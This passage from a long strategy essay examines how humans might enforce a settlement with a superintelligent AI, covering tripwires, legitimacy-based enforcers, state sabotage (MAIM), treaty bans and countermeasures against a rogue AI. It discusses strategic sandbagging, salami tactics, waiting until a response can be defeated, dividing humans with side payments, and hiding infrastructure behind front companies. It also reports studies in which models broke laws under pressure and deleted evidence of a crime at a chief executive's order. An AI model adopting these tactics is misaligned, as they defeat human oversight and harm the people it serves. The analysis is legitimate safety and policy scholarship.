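### What has to stand behind the wire

A tripwire leads to punishment only if every part of it works. If the detector, the link and the response each work nine times in ten when needed, punishment would follow about 73 per cent of breaches. That would deter the AI in the earlier example with a 20 per cent threshold, but not the one that could gain 1,000, whose threshold was 85 per cent. If the AI could cut the response's chance of success to one in ten, punishment would follow only about 8 per cent of breaches, and even a perfect detector and link would raise that only to 10 per cent.

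Schelling's soldiers could deter an attack because the American army and its nuclear weapons stood behind them. A tripwire for a superintelligence would need comparable backing, such as the ability to cut off its electricity, a rival AI of similar strength, or armed forces that it could not disable first. If the AI could defeat all of these, the tripwire would only alert people.

In the experiment on American opinion, support for intervention fell sharply when success looked unlikely. If human governments behaved the same way, a superintelligence that became able to defeat the response would also weaken their will to order it. An automatic response avoids this problem, provided that the AI cannot interfere with the machinery that carries it out.

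Speed would make a fait accompli easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests that an AI could move its operations somewhere safer while a committee was still deciding how to respond.

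Reiter and Poast recommend larger forward forces, partly because these can slow an attacker until reinforcements arrive. They accept that delay works less well against an attacker who can wait. North Vietnam fought on against a large American army because it was willing to bear a long war. A superintelligence as patient as Thompson expects would also be hard to deter by delay.

### Why a capable AI might appear weak

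Even a strong response depends on a detector that works. A rule of halting every highly capable AI can defeat the detector by giving such AIs a reason to hide their ability, as Mohseni points out. In his game, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or misaligned, and its ability gives no information about its alignment. A low-capability AI can only appear weak. A highly capable one can show its ability or hide it at some loss to itself, and an evaluation sometimes exposes the hiding. Humans see the result and either let the AI continue or halt it, in which case everyone gets nothing.

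In an example with invented figures, humans gain 10 from letting a weak AI continue and 50 from letting a capable aligned one continue, but lose 100 if the capable AI is misaligned. Half of the capable AIs are misaligned, so humans would lose 25 on average by letting a known capable AI continue, and they halt it. A capable AI gains 100 from continuing and loses 10 by hiding its ability, and the evaluation exposes one in five attempts to hide. Hiding therefore gives it 70 on average, while showing its ability gives it nothing.

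An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide as a misaligned one, because if it continues it can also do the good for humans that it cares about. So both kinds hide. A low score no longer shows that an AI is weak, and humans who discover that an AI has hidden its ability have learned nothing about its alignment. If V is what continuing is worth to the AI, q the chance that the evaluation exposes hiding, and c the cost of hiding, the AI hides when

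c < (1 − q)V

With the figures in this game, humans still trust low scores as long as no more than one AI in three is capable. If one in five is capable, humans get an average of 4 from each AI they evaluate, half of the 8 they would get if every AI showed its true ability. If more than one in three were capable, humans would do better to stop trusting low scores, and there would be no stable outcome in which each player always made the same choice.

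The result is a theorem about a simplified game, and it assumes that AIs value continuing and understand the rule. Better evaluations would help, but in the example they would have to expose nine in ten attempts before AIs stopped benefiting from hiding. Mohseni also thinks his result suggests that detection may get worse as AIs become more capable.

### Triggers that are harder to evade

Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. If humans also had evidence about alignment, they might let some highly capable AIs continue. In the example, letting a capable AI continue is worthwhile if the chance that it is misaligned is below one in three. An aligned AI would then have a reason to show both its ability and its alignment. But a misaligned AI would try to produce the same evidence, so this works only if the evidence is hard to fake.

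A trigger can instead depend on something that an AI cannot change by failing a test, such as the computing power used to train it, which regulators could measure at the data centre or through functions built into chips. But computing power is an increasingly poor guide to ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in training falls by about two-thirds every year. On that trend, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow a model as capable as one trained with 27 times as much computation when the limit was set. An AI that improved itself by finding better algorithms might never reach the limit.

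An AI's conduct could also trigger a response. If copying itself to a machine without permission always led to a shutdown, the AI could avoid the shutdown only by not making such copies, as the settlement requires. Hiding its ability to copy itself would not help. But the AI could wait until it was strong enough to defeat the response and then break the terms openly. It could also advance in steps that each seem too small to justify a shutdown, which Schelling called salami tactics.

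Conduct triggers would therefore work best on acts that the AI must complete before it can defeat the response, such as building its own power stations or chip factories. Mohseni's proposal to track AI's dependence on humans could supply such a trigger. Humans might agree to halt any expansion that would let an AI's data centres run without human workers. Factories and power stations are easier to see than an AI's skills, although an AI could own them through companies that seemed to be under human control.

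Humans could also give a capable AI a reason to reveal itself by replacing the halt with a milder response. Suppose they let any AI that showed its ability continue under restrictions, and the AI valued this at 75. Showing its ability would then be better for it than hiding it, which it values at 70. Humans would still be tempted to halt the AI once they knew what it could do, so it would believe their promise only if the restrictions made letting it continue better for them than halting it. If the restrictions cut the damage from a misaligned AI from 100 to 30 and left the benefit from an aligned one at 50, humans would gain 10 on average by keeping their promise. The restrictions would have to hold against a highly capable AI.

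## Enforcers that rely on legitimacy

Legitimacy is the belief that people ought to follow an authority's rulings, apart from any fear of its force. An authority can restrain a stronger party if that party, or enough of the people around it, holds this belief. Courts depend on it when they order governments to release prisoners, pay damages or abandon policies. An enforcer with legitimacy but little force would not need guarding as a Sysop would, since it could not overpower the parties it judged. Whether it could restrain a superintelligence depends on why strong parties obey weak authorities.

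### Why governments obey courts

In 1788 Alexander Hamilton described the weakness of courts in the 78th of *The Federalist Papers*, which urged Americans to ratify their new constitution. The executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, he wrote, while the judiciary has "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment". He meant this as reassurance that the courts could do little to threaten people's rights. But he added that courts need the executive's help even to carry out their judgments. A court can rely on the government's police when it rules against a thief, but it has no other force to call on when it rules against the government itself.

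Governments might comply anyway for two reasons. Officials may believe they ought to obey, which the psychologist Tom Tyler thinks is the main reason people obey the law. Or they may expect voters, legislators and soldiers to turn against them once a court has publicly named a breach. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. The Court could not have seized them, but he gave them up. He may have thought presidents should obey the Court, but he also knew that Congress was considering impeaching him.

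Belief in an enforcer's legitimacy and fear of what others would do usually lead a ruler to act the same way, so it is hard to tell which motive is at work. A ruler who obeyed out of belief might continue to obey even with no one left to fear, while a ruler who obeyed out of fear would stop.

### How citizens can hold a ruler to the law

Barry Weingast, who also worked on the study of medieval merchants, formally modeled the second motive in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). He assumes that rulers respect limits only when it is in their interest. Citizens can make it in a ruler's interest by acting together against one who oversteps. Weingast therefore treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem, which citizens find hard to solve by themselves because their situations differ.

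An invented example shows the difficulty. Farmers and traders each have 10 a year, and their ruler seizes 4 from each. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the ruler backs down and they keep their property. If only one resists, the seizure succeeds and that group also loses the 1 it spent resisting.

| | Traders resist | Traders give in |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | 9 each | Farmers 5, traders 6 |
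| Farmers give in | Farmers 6, traders 5 | 6 each |

Each group does best by doing whatever the other does. Resisting is worthwhile for either group only if it thinks the other is at least 25 per cent likely to join it. If each group puts the chance at 20 per cent, neither resists, and each ends up with 6 when it could have had 9. A court that declares the seizure unlawful doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so its power depends entirely on what people expect one another to do after the ruling. Every farmer now knows that the traders have heard the ruling too. If this raises each group's estimate above 25 per cent, both resist, and a ruler who foresees that will leave their property alone.

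A shrewder ruler would rob only the farmers. The traders would then have 10 if they stayed out and 9 if they helped, so they would stay out if there were only one year. They have a reason to help only if they could be robbed later. Suppose the ruler would pick a victim at random every year, and that resisting him together once would stop him for good. Traders who stay out would average 8 in later years, while traders who help would give up 1 this year and have 10 in each later year. They will help if they value next year's income at least a third as much as this year's. If the ruler gives half of what he takes to the group he spares, helping lowers the traders' income by 3 this year and raises it by only 1 in each later year, so the threshold rises to three-quarters.

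This mutual defence also requires the groups to recognise the same acts as violations. If the traders think the farmers owed the money as tax, they will not help, and the farmers may refuse to help them later. A constitution or a court can define what counts as a violation, much as a coastline can serve as an agreed boundary in Schelling's account of focal points.

### What peacekeepers achieve without force

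Peacekeeping offers more evidence, because many missions are too weak to defeat anyone. In a 1997 article, Walter doubted that observers without military backing would do much good. But in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the statistical research and found a strong link between peacekeepers and reduced violence, despite well-known problems in the data. They urged researchers to study how, when and why peacekeeping works rather than whether it does.

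*Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004), which compares missions by how much force they may use, is the most useful of these studies for judging weak enforcers. It follows 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars until the end of 1999. Peacekeepers went to 41 of them. At first sight they made almost no difference, because war resumed in 42 per cent of cases without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of cases with them.

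But UN missions rarely went where one side had won outright, which is where peace tends to last. Where a war after 1989 had ended without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them. Fortna estimated that the presence of peacekeepers after 1989, whether from the UN or elsewhere, cut the risk of another war by nearly 70 per cent, after allowing for how the war had ended, its length and death toll, the number of factions and the country's wealth.

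The first three kinds of mission in the table below need the warring parties' consent. An enforcement mission does not.

| Type of mission | What it brings | Cases since 1989 | Estimated change in risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Small teams of unarmed monitors | 7 | −81% |
| Traditional | Lightly armed troops who usually may fire only in self-defence | 8 | −86% |
| Multidimensional | Similar troops, plus civilians who monitor elections, police and human rights | 7 | −53% |
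| Enforcement | A larger, better-armed force with authority to impose peace | 12 | −43% |

These numbers are too small to rank the types of mission. The four estimates are jointly significant, but individually only the one for traditional missions differs reliably from no effect, and only by a lenient standard. Enforcement missions also faced harder wars, since each involved at least three factions. The data do support the more modest claim that missions relying on consent did at least as well as missions that could impose peace. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an enforcer needs matching force on the spot.

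Fortna's results don't show that the parties complied out of respect, because she measured whether peace lasted, not why. A general may keep his troops in place because an unarmed observer's report could shame him, or because it could lose him foreign aid, and her results fit either motive.

She also found that peacekeepers, especially on missions that need consent, seldom went to countries with large armies. India, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines all resisted peacekeepers in their own civil wars while taking part in missions elsewhere. The record of consent-based missions therefore mostly covers weaker governments. A strong government or a superintelligence could decline such a mission.

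### Frozen conflicts and shared norms

Dennis Jett, a former American ambassador, thinks that peacekeepers often prolong disputes. In *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace*, he examines the twelve UN missions in place in 2023. The six oldest, in places such as Cyprus, Kashmir and the Golan Heights, began between 1948 and 1991, and he found no negotiations under way that would end any of them. He blames the incentives of political leaders. Leaders who settle a border must accept a loss and face angry nationalists at home. Leaving it unsettled does them little harm, and peacekeepers make it even easier to put off a settlement.

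Jett's best example is the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. UN troops watched the zone between the two armies while a commission decided on the border. Ethiopia obstructed the commission's work, and Eritrea cut off the peacekeepers' fuel in protest until they had to leave. After some further fighting, Ethiopia accepted the loss of territory. Jett infers that the mission's departure helped, because both sides then had to bear the burden of the conflict.

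Jett looks only at places that had peacekeepers, a method Fortna set out to correct. He also grants that missions after civil wars, the kind she studied, had some good results and mostly withdrew. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Fortna defines peace as the absence of war, while Jett wants the dispute resolved. Humans facing a superintelligence might welcome a conflict that stayed frozen forever. But a ceasefire line does not stop either side from growing stronger, and an AI could use the quiet years to build up until it no longer needed the line.

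*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* argues the opposite, that weak outsiders can help produce a real settlement. It says shared political norms can replace forceful guarantees, because former enemies have less to fear from disarming if they all come to see elections, opposition parties and a restrained army as the proper way to compete for power. Fortna's data list Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala as still at peace in 1999, each after a UN mission.

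The three cases cannot show how much the norms contributed, because the missions, foreign pressure and exhaustion were all present too. Walter, for example, counts Nicaragua as a success for outside guarantees. The rebels and officers got their norms from growing up in countries with constitutions and elections, however fraudulent, and knew what a fair version would look like. A superintelligence would instead start with whatever norms its training had given it.

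### Whether an AI would keep a promise for its own sake

Yudkowsky, who once proposed the Sysop, and the AI researcher Nate Soares think those norms would not include keeping promises to humans. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that cares nothing for humans but that humans could still shut down. If humans let it grow into a superintelligence, it promises to devote a good part of the universe's resources to a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares advise refusing, because the AI would have neither an inner nor a practical reason to keep its promise.

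Their argument about inner reasons starts from the fact that people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Keeping promises is useful among people who will deal with one another again, but natural selection could not easily produce the ability to calculate when a reputation matters, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. The process that trains AI systems is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. A capable AI would keep promises when doing so was useful and feel no reluctance to break them otherwise.

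Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence trained on examples of kept promises would learn only a distorted version of the lesson, just as the human taste for sugar and fat led to ice cream, which does little for reproduction. An AI with a taste for kept promises might, for instance, make and keep trillions of trivial ones with copies of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may honour their deals, but they regard the mature system as something like a different person, which may feel no more bound by those deals than most adults feel by promises they made at age four.

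The practical argument is again the commitment problem, since nobody could punish the AI once it had grown. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a sincere AI could not prove that it was sincere. They compare this to buying a car that costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it does not. The buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is above 80 per cent, and a salesman who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones.

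Programs that can inspect each other are better at cooperating. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even when their code differs. A promise can therefore shape later conduct if the recipient can tell in advance whether the other party will keep it. Two superintelligences might be able to tell this about each other, but humans cannot work out an AI's decisions from its code, let alone the decisions of the system it will become.

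The practical argument is hard to escape if the AI is indifferent to humans and beyond punishment. The argument about honour is a forecast about training, based on an analogy with evolution. Human history gives it mixed support. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, though Yudkowsky and Soares note that some treaties held and that some rulers generously rewarded foreign allies they no longer needed. An AI that valued its promises would have a reason to protect that value as it grew, much as Yudkowsky once expected a Friendly AI to want to stay Friendly. But he and Soares deny that training would instil the right value in the first place.

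Yudkowsky and Soares hold humans to the same standard. They think it was wrong when some users in 2024 promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a more thorough answer and never meant to pay. Their reason is that honest dealing is owed to anything that can make a deal, whether or not it is conscious.

### Building respect for treaties into AI

Some legal scholars want to give AI an inner reason to obey the law. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that loyally carry out their users' instructions except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. It extends an earlier proposal for "law-following AI", whose proponents want agents to have a strong motivation to obey the law as one of their basic drives.

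Suppose a treaty bans attacks on power grids, and a government tells its agent to map the weak points of a neighbour's electricity network. The agent would first look for provisions that might apply and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it would consult other rules of international law or rulings by the treaty's arbitration body. It would then estimate how likely the mapping was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk exceeded what the treaty allows.

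The proposal aims to help states trust one another. A country that leads in AI might promise to share the benefits with its rivals, but its growing lead would create a commitment problem. The promise would be harder to break if the country's own agents refused to take part in a breach. Such agents could also reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

In a settlement between humans and a superintelligence, however, the AI would be a party to the treaty as well as an instrument of it. It would interpret the terms that bound it, and skilled lawyers find loopholes even in texts whose drafters thought there were none. An outside arbitrator could settle disputed readings, but the AI would obey the arbitrator only if it respected the treaty enough to do so. The treaty would then hold because of the AI's values.

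The proposal's supporters acknowledge that nobody can yet instil such values reliably. AI systems sometimes behave well during training because they recognise that humans are evaluating them. The reasoning a model writes out may also differ from how it reached its answer. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested models on questions of customary international law, the models described the correct method and gave plausible conclusions. Further questioning showed that they had not used that method and had drawn on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, and they also think that weaker AIs may keep their word. The dispute is about whether an AI that respects a treaty would still respect it after growing into a superintelligence.

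### Whether present models put law above instructions

No experiment can settle that dispute yet, but several have tested whether current AI systems obey the law when they are given a reason not to. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant at an invented company. A state regulation required environmentally certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest uncertified vendor charged $2,800, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the penalty and the pressure from colleagues, and ran each combination 25 times.

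When the rule was worded as a command with no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Across all wordings and penalties, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. Some models obeyed almost regardless of the penalty, as Tyler's theory predicts people will when they accept an authority. Others seemed to weigh the fine against the savings.

Stating a small penalty sometimes made matters worse. When the researchers told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, equal to the extra cost of complying, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 per cent to 34. It returned to 100 when the fine was large and an audit likely. Similarly, parents at daycare centres studied by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as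 a price. These results suggest that when a party already accepts a rule, a weak threat may remove a better reason for following it and put a worse one in its place, whereas under the deterrence condition a small penalty can only add to the reasons for keeping the terms.

Pressure from inside the company greatly reduced compliance. Under a board policy that put cost first, five models complied only 0 to 4 per cent of the time, whatever the fine. When a colleague cited an urgent deadline and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. When the models were explicitly told to obey all laws regardless of what users asked, only one returned to full compliance under the same pressure.

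In these pressure tests, the researchers described the rule more vaguely, telling the models only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, so some models may have been unsure what it required. Ten of the twelve were also open-weight models, which anyone can download. Companies often choose these over the most advanced systems to save money.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports a harsher test that leaves less room for misunderstanding. Sixteen models were told to monitor staff messages at an invented company, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive and was now bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then ordered the AI to delete the employee's messages. Twelve of the models did so in at least half of their ten runs.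 The other four never did, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, deleted the messages in all ten runs.

This was a single scenario, and some models may have guessed that it was fictional. Still, the differences between models suggest that developers' choices can change whether such systems obey a superior over the law.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) compared AI agents with people on commercial tasks in which they could pick copyrighted material. When users told the agents to ignore the law, open-weight models picked far more of it, while proprietary models changed less. People whose instructions did not mention copyright picked it about as often as the proprietary models did. When the instructions required compliance, people complied better than every model. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which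 tests agents on ordinary requests that could lead them to break European law, also concludes that current training does not make them reliably lawful.

All of these systems receive instructions from people who can retrain them or switch them off. Their behavior shows how easily a user can displace a model's respect for law today, but not what a system would do if it had nothing to gain from pleasing anyone.

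### Naming a breach that others must punish

If an AI did not accept that it ought to obey, an authority could restrain it only by getting others to resist it. In the example of the farmers and traders, joint resistance always worked. Suppose the two groups face an AI and joint resistance might fail. Each group gets 9 if resistance works, 5 if it fails, and 6 if both give in. Joint resistance is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is greater than one in four. Below that chance, even a clear and widely trusted ruling gives neither group a reason to resist.

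An AI would not have to be that strong if it could keep people divided. The ruler in the example could give the spared group only part of what he took from the other. A superintelligence that could make new medicines or cheap energy could give away more. If it took 4 from one group each year and gave 4 to the other, with the victim chosen at random, each group would average 10 a year, the same as if they stopped the AI together. Neither group would gain by helping the other, however patient it was. The AI could also take things that made it stronger, such as land for power stations, and give out things that did not.

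A superintelligent AI could also choose breaches that people would dispute. A court's ruling coordinates people only if they trust the court, and the AI could cast doubt on the judges or bring cases in which many people would honestly side with it. Humans could make this harder by using only terms that an instrument can check, which would also suit a narrow guardian, and by agreeing on the response before any breach.

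An authority with little force could constrain a superintelligent AI only if the AI's own values included respect for the authority's rulings, or if other actors could stop or badly hurt the AI by acting together. The authority could not provide either condition itself. The other actors might include rival AIs. Governments are the obvious candidates today because they command most of the world's organised force, but the AI could pay any of them to stay out.

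## States as enforcers

States already enforce most of the agreements that people make. They run courts, collect fines and command armies, and no AI system can yet match them in force. To enforce a settlement between humans and a superintelligent AI, they would have to count as a third party, be strong enough, and stay strong and independent as AI improved. Whether they meet these conditions depends on whom they have to restrain. A government can raid a company that is training a dangerous model, but it may be unable to raid a superintelligence with copies running in forty countries.

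### Sabotage as a way to stop rival projects

States have the most power before a superintelligence exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states will use this power to stop one another from building one. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

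A state that raced to superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger every other state, and one that kept control could dominate the rest. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start. The danger sign that Hendrycks and his co-authors stress most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all the work of designing their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

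*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks a state's possible responses to a rival's AI project by severity. The state would begin by spying on the rival's developers, then secretly sabotage their training runs so that the finished model performed badly. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that a state could not shield its project from all of this. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

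Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to preserve this vulnerability, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and admitting inspectors, who could tell an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service.

MAIM is a form of denial because it aims to make the project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. They add that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it.

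### Whether rivals could see enough and stop enough

Every state under MAIM would be both a party and an enforcer, so each would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could judge well. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can produce a jump in ability without visible construction. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it cost far less than its American rivals. A state could also see a threat where there was none, and attack a rival that was buying chips for a national cloud-computing service.

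David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a related problem in *Refining MAIM*. A model that programs better is also better at AI research, so ordinary commercial progress leads towards an intelligence recursion without crossing a clear line. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage. Abecassis points out that a state can't make that threat credibly without knowing what its rival is doing.

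Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no one has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, long enough for rivals to act. If it took only days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, states would have to agree on an earlier limit.

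Even a state that saw the danger in time might only delay it. Abecassis notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both sides but never stopping either. He admits this is a small sample, and players in an exercise may behave differently from governments.

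A team at RAND, an American policy research institute, pointed out that a state ends up nearly as badly off if it gives up an AI programme as if it loses the programme to sabotage. This makes it hard to deter a state by threatening sabotage. Suppose giving up the programme is worth 60 to a state, and success is worth 1,000. If sabotage also leaves it with 60, the state should try unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If a failed attempt wastes money and leaves it with 40, sabotage still has to succeed about 98 per cent of the time to deter it. To lower that figure much, rivals would have to threaten broader harm, which Abecassis thinks is far more likely to start a war.

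Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, which is to threaten only the riskiest methods and leave other AI development alone. If a state could keep building AI in safer ways, and that were worth 800 to it, sabotage that left it with 40 would deter it from the risky methods if the sabotage succeeded about 21 per cent of the time. Rivals would have to be able to tell safer methods from riskier ones, which is again a problem of observation.

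In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND team, doubts that states would carry out the threat at all. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. With no obvious moment to strike, each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without their proposals. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the plan's premise that one country could pull decisively ahead, since American and Chinese systems seem to be only months apart.

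Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. He proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep pace with each other, and disperse and protect their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making AI infrastructure and society more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it. These measures would make war between states less tempting, but they could weaken states against an AI, because other governments would find it harder to destroy a well-protected data centre that an AI had taken over.

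The critics and defenders agree that sabotage could only buy time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that no such regime would last, because better chips and algorithms would let developers do more with fewer resources. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold for some years, until states had found a more reliable way to check on one another.

### Treaties to ban superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want states to ban superintelligence by treaty. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another online supplement to their book, they argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so a government that understood this would want the ban and help enforce it. They grant that a reckless leader might gamble if he thought superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of making his country rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. To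 deter such leaders, they want the United States, China, Russia and other powers to announce that they would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to their survival. If a state persisted, the treaty's members would use military force. Yudkowsky had already called, in *Time* in 2023, for countries to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because states that cannot check on one another will suspect secret work and carry on. They write that without the threat of force, states will renege on treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares would also use force, so the two groups disagree largely about where to set the limit. Their ban would stop development well before a recursion. Abecassis also favours early limits, for example on making advanced chips or gathering them into large data centres,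 because other states can observe factories and buildings more easily than a model's abilities. Early limits would, however, deprive people of some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with the record of nuclear weapons. Governments have limited the number of nuclear powers for eighty years, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian sites to disrupt a possible weapons programme. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even North Korea, which built its bombs in defiance of international law, has not used them. But North Korea did build them, and the world has survived this and other breaches of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, it would not survive even one breach of a ban on superintelligence.

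A ban that held would prevent the shift in power that makes an AI's promises worthless, because the superintelligence would never be built. The treaty would therefore be an agreement among humans, like the one that Goertzel's AI nanny would enforce. MAIM is also an arrangement among humans, since its threat to bomb a data centre works on a president or chief executive who wants to keep the centre. Neither plan includes a way to hold a superintelligence to its word once it is running.

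### Countermeasures against an AI at large

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, considers what a government could do if prevention failed. He assumes that an AI has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: damaging electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system.

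He finds none of them reliable. Nobody can predict how much equipment the explosions would disable, but they could wreck the power and communications that humans would need to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for an attack. The internet has so many alternative routes that it probably can't be shut down completely, and a capable AI might find ways around a partial shutdown. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

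Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would hunt it down and delete it. The hunter might be too slow to win if humans controlled it tightly, but giving it enough independence to win might make it a second problem. Its main advantage would be computing power, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines.

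The study is preliminary work by a single researcher, and it leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it. Its evidence comes from engineering studies and reasoning about a hypothetical opponent, since no such AI has existed. The rogue AI that Vermeer considers need not be a superintelligence, which would presumably be harder to stop. He concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and agree on joint responses before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would probably fail.

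Governments would also have to work out what was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents found that identifying the attacker was essential to shaping the international response. A superintelligence could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a hostile state.

### Enforcing human promises to AIs

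A state is in a stronger position when a human has made a promise to an AI, because it has plenty of power to make a company pay a debt. Salib and Goldstein propose using this power to reduce the danger of conflict. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, all of which corporations already have.

They consider two simpler approaches and reject both. Laws that only imposed duties on AIs would add little, because an AI that already expects humans to switch it off has little to fear from a fine. A right not to be shut down would benefit AIs only at humans' expense, and humans could revoke it. Trade can benefit both sides. For example, humans might give an AI computing power for its own purposes in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and a court can enforce a bargain of that size.

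Enough small bargains could make peace the better choice for both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and a surprise attack 5,000. If trade adds 300 a year to each side's gains from peace, and each values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, trade is worth 3,000 in total. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than a surprise attack. If each side valued next year's gains at only 80 per cent of this year's, trade would be worth 1,500, and a surprise attack would still be worth more than peace.

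Even in the favourable case, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack too. With these figures, a side does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to keep it. Courts would help indirectly by making trade worth having, but they could not stop a war themselves. The arrangement would also weaken if AIs stopped needing anything that humans sell, as Mohseni expects.

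Legal rights might also make it easier to impose duties on AIs. Once an AI owned property and could expect to keep trading, it would have something to lose if a court punished it. This would raise the value of complying in the deterrence condition, so courts would need to catch fewer breaches. Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as necessary for any further law that binds AIs directly.

### A human who can sue for an AI

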